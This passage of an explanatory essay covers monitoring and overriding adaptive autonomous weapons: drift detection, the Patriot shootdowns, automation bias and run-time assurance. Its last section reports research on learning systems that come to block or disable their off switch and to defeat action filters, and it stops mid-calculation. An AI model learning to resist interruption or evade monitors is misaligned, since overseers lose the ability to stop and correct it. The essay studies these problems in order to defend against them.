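The office could lower the threshold to ln 10, or about 2.3, which would halve the average delay to around 55 engagements but cause more false alarms. If nothing has changed and the rate is still 1%, the higher threshold gives a false alarm about once in every 7,000 engagements, and the lower one about once in every 570. A false alarm might ground a fleet in the middle of a war. After a few of them, people may stop taking the alarm seriously.

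This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the office learns the true result of every engagement. Someone would have to inspect a wreck at sea, or at least watch good video of it. If investigators recognise only half of the wrong attacks, the apparent rate after the change is 2.5%, and at that rate the score has almost no upward trend. It will eventually cross the threshold by chance, but on average only after about 400 engagements, including about twenty wrong attacks. The ground station in the earlier example counted every silenced radar as a success, so a test based on its records would never raise an alarm.

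A larger change shows up sooner. If half of all engagements suddenly went wrong, the score would pass the threshold within about six engagements. The slow and partial changes that learning in operation can produce are hard to detect this way.

### Watching inputs and internal signals

A munition may examine dozens of radar signals for every one it attacks, so monitoring those signals produces evidence much faster than counting attacks does, and before anyone is hurt.

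Suppose engineers track one measurement of each signal, such as its pulse rate, and the average on this coast has shifted by one standard deviation from the training data. If the measurements follow a bell curve, each one raises the CUSUM score by 0.5 on average (half the square of the shift). The score then reaches the same threshold of 4.6 after about nine signals, rather than 110 engagements. With a shift of half a standard deviation, it takes about 37 signals. These figures assume that the signals are independent, so ten readings of one boat's radar would not count as ten signals.

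This method detects new surroundings rather than bad behaviour, so a harmless new type of radar on a ferry might set it off. It would also have missed the drifting engagement threshold described earlier, because the signals reaching the munition had not changed. An alarm set to sound when the threshold was 0.03 away from its tested value would have caught that drift after six engagements.

Comparing a network's weights shows that it has changed but gives little indication of whether the change matters. An alternative is to monitor the network's internal signals, the numbers it computes between input and output.

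Qiao Gu and colleagues did this for robots in the 2025 paper *SAFE*, using the same kind of large model as the forgetting experiments. They recorded the models' internal signals during successful and failed attempts at various tasks, and trained a small detector to turn those signals into a failure score. The detector also worked on tasks that were not in its training data, and it balanced accuracy and early warning better than the other methods they compared it with.

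This is encouraging evidence that a network's internal signals can reveal a problem before the outcome does, but it does not transfer directly to the munition. Gu's team had labelled examples of failure, and their robots were failing at the intended task. A munition that competently attacks the wrong boat may produce internal signals much like those of one that is succeeding. Retraining could also alter these signals, so engineers would have to recheck the detector after every update.

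### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot applied classification rules that engineers had programmed. It did not learn, and nothing suggests that the rules changed during the war. The case is evidence about human supervision of a fast, highly automated weapon.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

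On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

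The inquiry found many contributory factors. The programmed criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on missile types from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

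The inquiry also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The crew had enough time to hold fire, but they lacked the information to judge that the symbol was wrong, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. As Hawley describes, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker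 found the F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

The second look was a sensible safeguard with a person in the chain, but it failed because that person either did not know or did not remember how the machine would respond to the order. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not terminating the engagement after launch, when there was supposedly enough evidence to do so. Hawley thinks this was hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

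The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This regained control in the sense that it confined the weapon, and nobody had to repair the software first. It also largely removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls: the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed poorly, air-defence systems shared too little information, and the protocol for operating Patriot did not suit the war. The protocol was largely automatic and suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

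With those numbers, even a very accurate classifier was dangerous. If it had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four friendly aircraft as missiles, alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alerts would have been false, even though it classified 99.99% of flights correctly. A crew told only how rarely the system made mistakes would have had good reason to trust it.

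The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. *Machine Failing* (2024) also counts the Patriot shootdowns among accidents that flaws in buying and developing software helped cause. Hawley agrees that design matters, but he is much less confident that operators can do what the Board asked of them.

### Why people supervise badly

After the shootdowns, the general in charge asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that when it fails they need time to understand what is happening before they can act usefully. Hawley considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

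Boulanin and colleagues describe two opposite errors of trust. In automation bias, people rely too heavily on the machine and stop checking it. In under-trust, they ignore or override it without good reason, typically after too many false alarms. A supervisor of a weapon that has adapted could easily make either error, and which one depends mostly on the weapon's past record. After two hundred good flights, for example, the operator is more likely to assume that the munition has found a real radar.

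In a 1993 laboratory experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers spent four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction that the automation missed. For some volunteers the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose automation had constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the volunteers' only task, they did it well whether the reliability was constant or varied.

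Steady performance led people to shift their attention to their other work, so the problem was not simply that people can't watch a screen. An operator who controls several munitions, talks to a commander and reads intelligence reports is in a similar position, but has much more at stake than a volunteer in a simulation.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to perform a military task, identifying aircraft, and gave them advice, some of it from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public taking a survey, so the result is weak evidence of how often a trained crew would err. But it suggests that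 a short introduction to AI could make operators more trusting without improving their judgement.

### How far training and better displays can help

To some extent, these are failures of preparation, which armed forces can fix. According to Hawley, the Army came to accept after 2003 that Patriot is not always right. It added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like the shootdowns into its training and taught crews to query the system's classifications. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent over $55 million since the Gettysburg incident correcting deficiencies in that ship's type of combat system, and has begun 15 training initiatives.

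Displays can help too. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that an interface show how accurate its information is likely to be and keep operators mentally involved in the task. The munition's display could show the radar signal beside the nearest examples from the training data, not just a red box marked "target". An operator might then see that the signal resembles nothing in testing. This would shorten the judging step, which is the longest in all three columns of the table.

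However, a display can only show what the system detects. The sailors on watch aboard the Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was failing, so the absence of a friendly reply looked like evidence of an enemy. Similarly, if a munition's confidence scores had drifted along with its behaviour, the display would show high confidence in a wrong target.

Hawley is also sceptical about how much the Army changed. As of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved operators on before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned. Hawley considers simulators only a partial remedy because extreme situations are hard to train for. A weapon that adapts makes this worse, because operators cannot rehearse a behaviour that did not exist when programmers wrote the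 exercise.

That may be too pessimistic about weapons with longer timelines. A crew with two minutes to examine a selected target is in a far better position than a Patriot crew. In the 1993 experiment, people monitored well when they had no other task, so dedicated monitors might notice much of what a busy operator misses.

Human supervisors would also be expensive. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that a group of unmanned vehicles needs one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. A single munition with one payload would need three people, and a group of 20 such munitions would need 41. Armed forces that buy autonomous weapons so that a few people can run many of them are unlikely to accept that ratio, which is one reason designers look for automatic overrides that can act within the eight seconds of a dive.

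## Overrides that work without understanding the learned software

The US Air Force already has an automatic override that works on this time scale. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Then a program called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

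The program intervened because it calculated from the jet's position and motion that a crash was imminent. It had no information about why the jet was diving. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce a method that engineers also apply to learned software.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance puts a simple, thoroughly checked program between a complicated controller and the machine it steers. In the loitering munition, it would work like this:

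1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a heading and a speed, many times a second.
2. The run-time monitor calculates whether the munition could still respect its limits after that action.
3. If it could, a switch passes the action on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch discards the action and hands the munition to the fallback controller, which might turn back and circle.

To prove that the munition never leaves its permitted area, engineers have to verify the position sensor, the monitor, the switch, the fallback controller and the motors, but not the learned controller, because the proof covers any command it could output. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds whatever the main controller is, and that engineers can change it without repeating the verification.

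The second premise of the argument for pessimism is therefore false for this kind of control. Even if the munition's weights had drifted for months and nobody knew how, the munition would still turn back at the boundary.

The proof holds only if the learned software cannot overwrite the monitor's memory or bypass the switch, which is a reason to run the software and the monitor on separate processors. The munition must also brake and turn as well as the engineers assumed. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. A munition may be safe but of little use if its learned software heads for the boundary every few minutes.

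### When the monitor has to act

A monitor that waits for the munition to reach the boundary acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no driver could now prevent the crash. The car is therefore outside the safe set, which they define as a set of states from which the controller can keep the system within its limits for all future time.

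Suppose the munition is a multi-rotor drone that can brake in the air, and it is flying straight at its boundary at 30 metres per second. The fallback controller can slow it by 5 m/s², and half a second passes before the brakes take effect:

distance covered during the delay = 30 × 0.5 = 15 m

braking distance = 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 m

The monitor must therefore act at least 105 metres before the boundary. More generally, the munition is in the safe set as long as

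distance to boundary ≥ speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 60 metres per second the distance rises to 390 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

A winged munition can't stop in the air, so its fallback must be a turn. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², its turning radius is 30² / 5 = 180 metres, and the monitor must act 195 metres before the boundary. Damage also matters. If a worn rotor cuts the drone's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 127.5 metres to stop and overshoots the boundary by 22.5 metres, even if the monitor acts when it should.

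Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but margins use up space. In a strip 400 metres wide, the healthy drone has 190 metres in which it can fly at full speed towards either edge, while the winged munition has only 10 metres.

Early interventions also annoy people. During the development of Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from their choices that pilots would accept an intervention if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the jet could still recover. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

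The designers must also decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the munition is safe again, a munition that has adapted may fly towards the boundary repeatedly until its battery runs out. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until some condition is met, such as a reset by the operator. Latching seems the better default here, since whatever sent the munition towards the boundary the first time is probably still there.

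### Limits on time, area and engagements

The same design can enforce several of the limits that a commander might use to confine a weapon:

| Limit | What the monitor measures | Response | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area | Position | Brake or turn back | An enemy transmits false coordinates |
| Duration | Time since launch | End the search and ditch | A restart resets the clock |
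| Number of engagements | Firing commands | Disconnect the firing circuit | The permitted engagements hit the wrong targets |

A limit on engagements can force people to check for changes, though it can't prevent the first mistaken attack. When the munitions' shared engagement threshold drifted downwards, the ground station could have released them in batches of ten and required someone to compare the settings with the tested ones after each batch. That person would then have found a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.80 while the fishing boat was still safe.

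When the time runs out, the weapon has to become harmless. It can self-destruct, which means blowing itself up or otherwise wrecking itself. It can also self-deactivate, which means permanently losing a part it needs, for example when the battery that powers its fuse runs flat. Using both is sensible because the battery will still run flat if the self-destruct mechanism fails.

The 1996 landmine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires both self-destruction and self-deactivation in mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with self-deactivation as a backup, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and self-destruction fails 10% of the time, the backup can fail at most 1% of the time.

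A battery that runs down over months is too slow a safeguard for a munition that searches for 40 minutes. A separate hardware timer could disconnect the munition's firing circuit after 45 minutes, whatever the learned software was doing. The explosive would remain intact, and someone could find it. Self-destruction usually gets rid of the explosive, but the munition explodes wherever it is, which could be above a fishing boat.

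### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The public evidence on how overrides perform when a controller's behaviour changes in flight is better for aircraft than for weapons. The earliest of three useful cases is the X-15, an American rocket aircraft that flew to the edge of space. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive control system, the MH-96.

Unlike a neural network, the MH-96 adapted only one number for each axis of rotation. This number, the gain, set how far the control surfaces moved in response to a given error. An aircraft needs larger movements in thin air than in thick air. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the control system was on the verge of oscillating, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size.

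The MH-96 adaptive control system had several overrides. Fixed-gain channels ran in parallel to keep the gain from falling too low, and monitoring circuits disconnected faulty channels. The pilot could reduce the gain by hand, steer with a separate manual system of small thrusters, or disengage the MH-96.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the trouble to an experiment in a wingtip pod, whose motor began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The MH-96, the aircraft's adaptive control system, responded to the electrical noise much as it would to a real oscillation, by lowering its gains.

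This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, but above it the X-15 steered with thrusters, which the MH-96 switched on and off according to the gain. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, reports that low gains kept the automatic thrusters off most of the time above the atmosphere. Nothing in the cockpit indicated this. Adams eventually switched to the manual thrusters, but he apparently misread a display and turned the aircraft sideways to its path. It entered a spin at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014).

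One of the protective circuits, meant to detect a failed gyroscope, then made things worse. It reacted to the speed of the spin by cutting off the sensor signal to the yaw damper, which resists sideways rotation. Adams again got no indication of this.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet with its gains at maximum. The tail surfaces began swinging back and forth as fast as they could move, which kept the MH-96 from lowering the gain as the air thickened. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

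Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging the MH-96 when Adams switched to the manual thrusters would probably have prevented the fatal oscillation. The procedure called for this, and the evidence suggests that he forgot. Disengaging it required no understanding of the electrical noise, but he had to remember to do it under an extreme workload. Thompson and Welsh write that he failed to reduce the gain because of the lack of any warning, the violent motion or the g-forces.

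Accounts of the accident differ in how much they blame adaptation. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the anomalous behaviour in simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96 and proposed a provably correct replacement. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the untested experiment and on ground controllers, who told Adams he was in good shape despite clear signs of malfunction. Thompson and Welsh hold that adaptation was partly responsible. That seems right, because the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain. An automatic monitor could have measured that oscillation and reduced the gain without anyone diagnosing the problem.

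### NASA's F-15 and its learning networks

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that changed their weights in flight to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. Engineers simulated the damage by freezing one half of the horizontal tail or changing how the small forward wings responded so that the aircraft became less stable. The networks then adjusted the roll, pitch and yaw commands to reduce the resulting errors.

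This design was close to textbook run-time assurance. The networks ran on a single research computer with no backup. The limits on their commands ran in the aircraft's four-channel flight computers, which could disconnect the networks and return to conventional control. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) reports that the pilot also had three ways to disengage the system.

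The first monitor disconnected the networks when a measurement such as acceleration passed a fixed limit, which was too late. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe what happened when engineers inserted a sudden, sustained pitch-up command to represent a failed network. The monitor tripped at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. A monitor that waits until the munition reaches its boundary has the same flaw. With a similar command in roll, the first monitor never tripped.

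The engineers replaced it with a "floating limiter", which puts a moving window around each network command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed. The window follows the command slowly, so a command that keeps moving quickly in one direction reaches the edge. The limiter then slows the command and signals the network to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disconnects the network. With this design, the same pitch-up failure produced only about 2.3 g.

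These rules worked without referring to what any weight meant. When the pilots deliberately disengaged the system during hard turns and rolls, the aircraft's reactions were benign. Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS* that the safety limits triggered disengagements only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

But the limiter was built to prevent violent commands, and milder commands within its limits could still make the aircraft fly badly. Adaptation to the frozen tail reduced some unwanted motion but introduced a tendency for pilot and aircraft to oscillate against each other. With the network on, one pilot rated the sideways handling in precise formation flying 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

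The team also wanted to monitor stress on the airframe, which is much harder to calculate than acceleration. Their model predicted 45 loads and needed more memory than the flight processor had. Bomben and colleagues later judged that it would not have been accurate enough anyway. The team instead used it before flights and in the control room, and restricted the tests to manoeuvres with low predicted loads. A monitor that needs a complicated model starts to have the same problems as the software it checks.

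### The X-62A and its machine-learning pilots

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16. Four teams flew different AI agents on it under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA (DARPA, 2023). According to DARPA's *ACE*, the first mock dogfights in the air between such agents and a human-piloted F-16 began in 2023 and continued in 2024.

People made the software changes that DARPA and the Air Force describe. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That pace would have been unlikely if every change had required a full new proof of safety. The test team could instead rely on safety pilots on board, who had an independent means of disengaging the AI. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the pilots never had to use it during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) adds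 that other fail-safes were in place and that, according to a DARPA video, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

This is encouraging about the agents but is little evidence about the override, since nobody needed it. The sample is also small. Even if all 21 flights had passed without a disengagement, the true rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. And the software kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same thing.

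A safety pilot can also be too slow to override some of these manoeuvres. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from collision, too little time for a person to notice and correct a mistake. Protection then has to come from rules that keep the aircraft out of such situations or from software that acts earlier.

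### Bad sensors, bad moments and dangerous fallbacks

Run-time assurance can fail even when the limit is a simple line on a map. If the monitor and the learned controller share a satellite receiver, one false signal gives both the wrong position. In the X-15, electrical noise reached a control system that was supposedly isolated from it.

Engineers respond by checking the monitor's own inputs. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitoring for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and rejecting readings outside a reasonable range. If the munition flies at 30 metres per second and its reported position jumps by 500 metres in a tenth of a second, the reading is obviously wrong. But an enemy could shift the reported position by only one metre per second. Each reading would look reasonable, but after ten minutes the error would be 600 metres, far more than the margin in the boundary example.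 A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as one that measures acceleration, may reveal the shift if its own errors build up more slowly.

The system then needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. This is sensible with a pilot on board, but on an unmanned weapon it is usually better for the monitor to block all attacks when it lacks a reliable position.

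Some moments are also bad for a handover. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a crash. The F-15 pilots flew in a wider formation than normal in case the system disengaged unexpectedly. A monitor that takes over at the very end of a munition's dive can at most prevent the warhead from exploding. Designers can instead have the monitor check the munition before the dive and let it dive only if it passes.

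Finally, the fallback may be dangerous. NASA considered a safe return from high altitude unlikely without the X-15's stabilising system, so a pilot who disengaged the MH-96 could not simply leave it off. Disengaging the network in the F-15 tests was less risky than it would be after real damage, because it returned the pilot to the baseline aircraft, whose tail worked. A pilot with a broken tail would have to fly the damaged aircraft without the network.

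Weapons have an advantage here because the decision to attack is separate from the task of staying in the air. A monitor can block the firing circuit while the learned software flies the munition home. Holding fire is a safe fallback for a munition that hunts radars, but not for a ship's air-defence system when a missile is approaching. Engineers may have to keep a second, rule-based firing mode for the ship's system, with the risks that Patriot's automatic mode showed.

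### What a monitor cannot measure

The monitors in these examples check quantities such as position, speed, time and acceleration. But the most important limits on a weapon concern people, such as the rules against attacking civilians or anyone who is surrendering. No instrument measures whether someone is a civilian or is surrendering, so perception software has to judge this from sensor data. A monitor for "never attack a civilian" would have to make the same judgement as the software it is supposed to check.

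Engineers could give the drifting munition's monitor a fixed rule that blocks any attack on an object scoring below 0.75. The fishing boat scores 0.62, so the rule would protect it however far the munition's own threshold drifted. But if the recognition network itself had changed and now gave the boat 0.90, the rule would allow the attack, because the monitor can compare the score with 0.75 but cannot tell whether the score is wrong.

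One option is to replace the judgement about a target with a measurable limit, such as an area without boats or a minimum target speed. An air-defence gun that can fire only at objects moving faster than 200 metres per second won't shoot at a fishing boat, whatever its classifier does, though it might still shoot at a friendly jet. Speed limits work badly for people on foot, since soldiers and civilians walk at the same speed. Area limits still depend on someone's judgement that the area is free of civilians, and boats can drift into it after that judgement is made.

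Another safeguard is to add a second classifier and allow an attack only if both approve it. Suppose each wrongly approves an attack on 5% of fishing boats. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 2.5 boats in every 1,000, compared with 50 for one classifier alone. But two networks trained on similar images tend to misclassify the same boats. If the second is wrong about 60% of the boats that the first gets wrong, the pair will still approve attacks on 30 boats in 1,000. Different sensors and separate training data would reduce these shared errors, and freezing the second network would stop it from changing along with the first. Its error rate would still be an estimate from tests, which may not hold in new surroundings.

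Surrender is even harder for a monitor to detect. Someone may raise their hands, wave a cloth or just put down a rifle, perhaps only seconds before an attack, and there are probably few good training images of these actions. A monitor could easily detect an agreed signal, such as a radio beacon, but people without a beacon can surrender too, and an enemy could use beacons to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

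Designers can also let the second check block an attack but never start one. If it wrongly blocks an attack, the weapon misses a target it could have hit. For example, a strict check might stop 97% of the attacks on boats that the first classifier approves, but also 20% of those on real air-defence radars. A commander hunting radars might well accept that, and could have a person review the blocked cases when there is time. The other 3% of attacks on boats would pass every automatic check on board.

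## Whether learning can make a system harder to switch off

Abort commands and run-time monitors both interrupt the learned software. In the earlier examples, the munition's weights drifted, but the drift did not make it harder to override. Software that learns from reward could become harder to override, because an interruption usually reduces its reward and the learning rule reinforces behaviour that increases reward.

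*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes how a robot could learn by accident to prevent people from switching it off. The robot learns by trial and error while a person occasionally presses a stop button to prevent damage. In one trial, the robot happens to block the way to the button. That trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so training strengthens the actions that led to it. The robot can learn this without a survival instinct or any information about the button.

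Researchers tested the idea in a simulated grid. The program earned 10 points for each step it spent on a goal square and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed a button that moved the program's character away from the goal. The program could also disable the button. With no presses, it went straight to the goal and earned 9,967 points per trial. When the presses began only after training had ended, it earned 5,655 points and did not disable the button. When the presses came during training, it learned to avoid them.

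A weapon that was never interrupted in training and no longer learns once deployed is like the program that left the button alone. Aborting an attack doesn't change how the weapon behaves afterwards. The weapon could become harder to switch off if it learns in operation, or if engineers retrain it on recordings that include aborted missions.

Researchers treat whether a system can be switched off as part of a broader property called corrigibility, roughly its openness to correction. Under the original 2015 definition, as given in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it evolves. The last part matters most for a weapon that adapts, since an abort command that worked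 in testing has to keep working after the weights have changed. Interruptibility, as Yudkowsky (2017) defines it in *Interruptibility*, is narrower and requires that an agent not learn from past interruptions to avoid future ones.

### How interruptions bias learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If each trip counts as one task, going outside earns an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. The person meant only to protect the robot from rain, but the interruptions lowered the reward it learned to expect from going outside.

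Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat the interruption as an action that the person temporarily forces on the robot, not as something that happens in its surroundings. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both store a value for each action in each situation. Leaving out step sizes and the discount on later rewards, they update it like this:

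Q-learning: value of an action = reward now + value of the best next action

Sarsa: value of an action = reward now + value of the next action actually taken

Once outside, the robot can carry a box, worth 1, or stop, worth 0. When it rains, the person forces it to stop. Q-learning still uses the value of the best action, so going outside is worth 1 however often the person intervenes. Sarsa uses the value of the forced action, so going outside is worth 0.5 on average if it rains half the time. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with one change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

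| Learning rule | How it treats the shutdown | Value of going outside | Choice, if sorting earns 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | As an event in the surroundings | 0.5 | Stay in |
| Q-learning | As a forced action | 1 | Go out |
| Sarsa | As a forced action | 0.5 | Stay in |
| Modified Sarsa | As a forced action, left out of the update | 1 | Go out |

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if its learned behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa have this property, but ordinary Sarsa does not. A safely interruptible system may still fail to receive a stop command, and its task may still be unsafe. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct.

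### What the proof depends on

The first two rows of the table show that what a system learns from an interruption depends heavily on how the interruption is recorded. Riedl and Harrison's program also used Q-learning, yet it learned to avoid the button, probably because the button moved the character around the grid and the learning rule recorded this as a change in the environment. A command to turn back could fit Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, with "turn back" recorded as the munition's action. If the operator destroys the munition and the recording simply ends, the scheme may not apply, because the learning rule could then attribute the lost reward to whatever the munition did just before.

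The proof for Q-learning also requires that the system can get from any situation to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely. A munition that explodes in combat can't meet these conditions, but a simulator can restart it, so the result suits simulated training much better than learning in combat. Even in simulation, the guarantee covers only where learning ends up after unlimited time, so it sets no limit on the bias after a thousand missions.

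The proof also requires that some button presses have no effect, though the share of such presses shrinks over time. If interruptions always succeeded, the system might never explore the situations in which people interrupt it. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance that a press fails can be as high as 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the number of steps, which is still about 7% after a million steps. Designers can reduce this chance by multiplying it by a small constant, but the system then learns more slowly about those situations. Deliberately ignoring some abort commands is tolerable in a simulator, but it is unacceptable when the weapon is over a fishing fleet.

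Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can be repaired so easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a paper presenting a set of small test environments, classes policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, as not safely interruptible without modification. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) sorts methods by what they optimise. Evolution strategies try out many whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They have an incentive to avoid situations where an override applies and to choose actions that do not trigger it, while Q-learning has neither incentive.

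Langlois and Everitt point out that a weapon trained with a method that ignores overrides will also fail to detect and avoid damage to itself. If a worn rotor turns the command "brake hard" into gentle braking, the weapon will plan as though it could still brake hard. Engineers who want a weapon to adapt to damage without learning from its operator's interventions need a learning rule that can distinguish the two, even though they can look alike in the data.

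All this applies to automatic monitors as well as people, because a monitor that turns the munition back at its boundary also overrides the action the learned software chose. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which a learning agent came to defeat a learned filter on its actions. This is a reason to be wary of using a second neural network to check a weapon's targets if the first keeps learning while subject to that check. A hand-written limit on speed or position has fewer loopholes than a learned check.

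One approach is to stop learning during an interruption, as the limiter on NASA's F-15 did. Riedl and Harrison argue that this is not enough in general, because a trial that ends early still earns less total reward. They propose switching the interrupted system to a simulation in which it keeps earning reward while a person moves the real machine to safety. For a weapon, the simulation would have to match a battlefield closely enough that the switch did not affect learning, which seems much harder than freezing the weights before the mission.

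*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the problem to groups of agents that learn at the same time. If an operator keeps recalling one munition, its neighbours may learn from what it does next, even though their own records contain no interruptions.

### The off-switch game

The warehouse robot learns its bias through trial and error, but a more capable system might calculate in advance whether to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models that choice. The machine's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can take a possible action at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the machine off.

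Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which.

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

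Now let learning raise the first probability to 0.95, and let the human make the wrong choice 30% of the time.

act at once: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5

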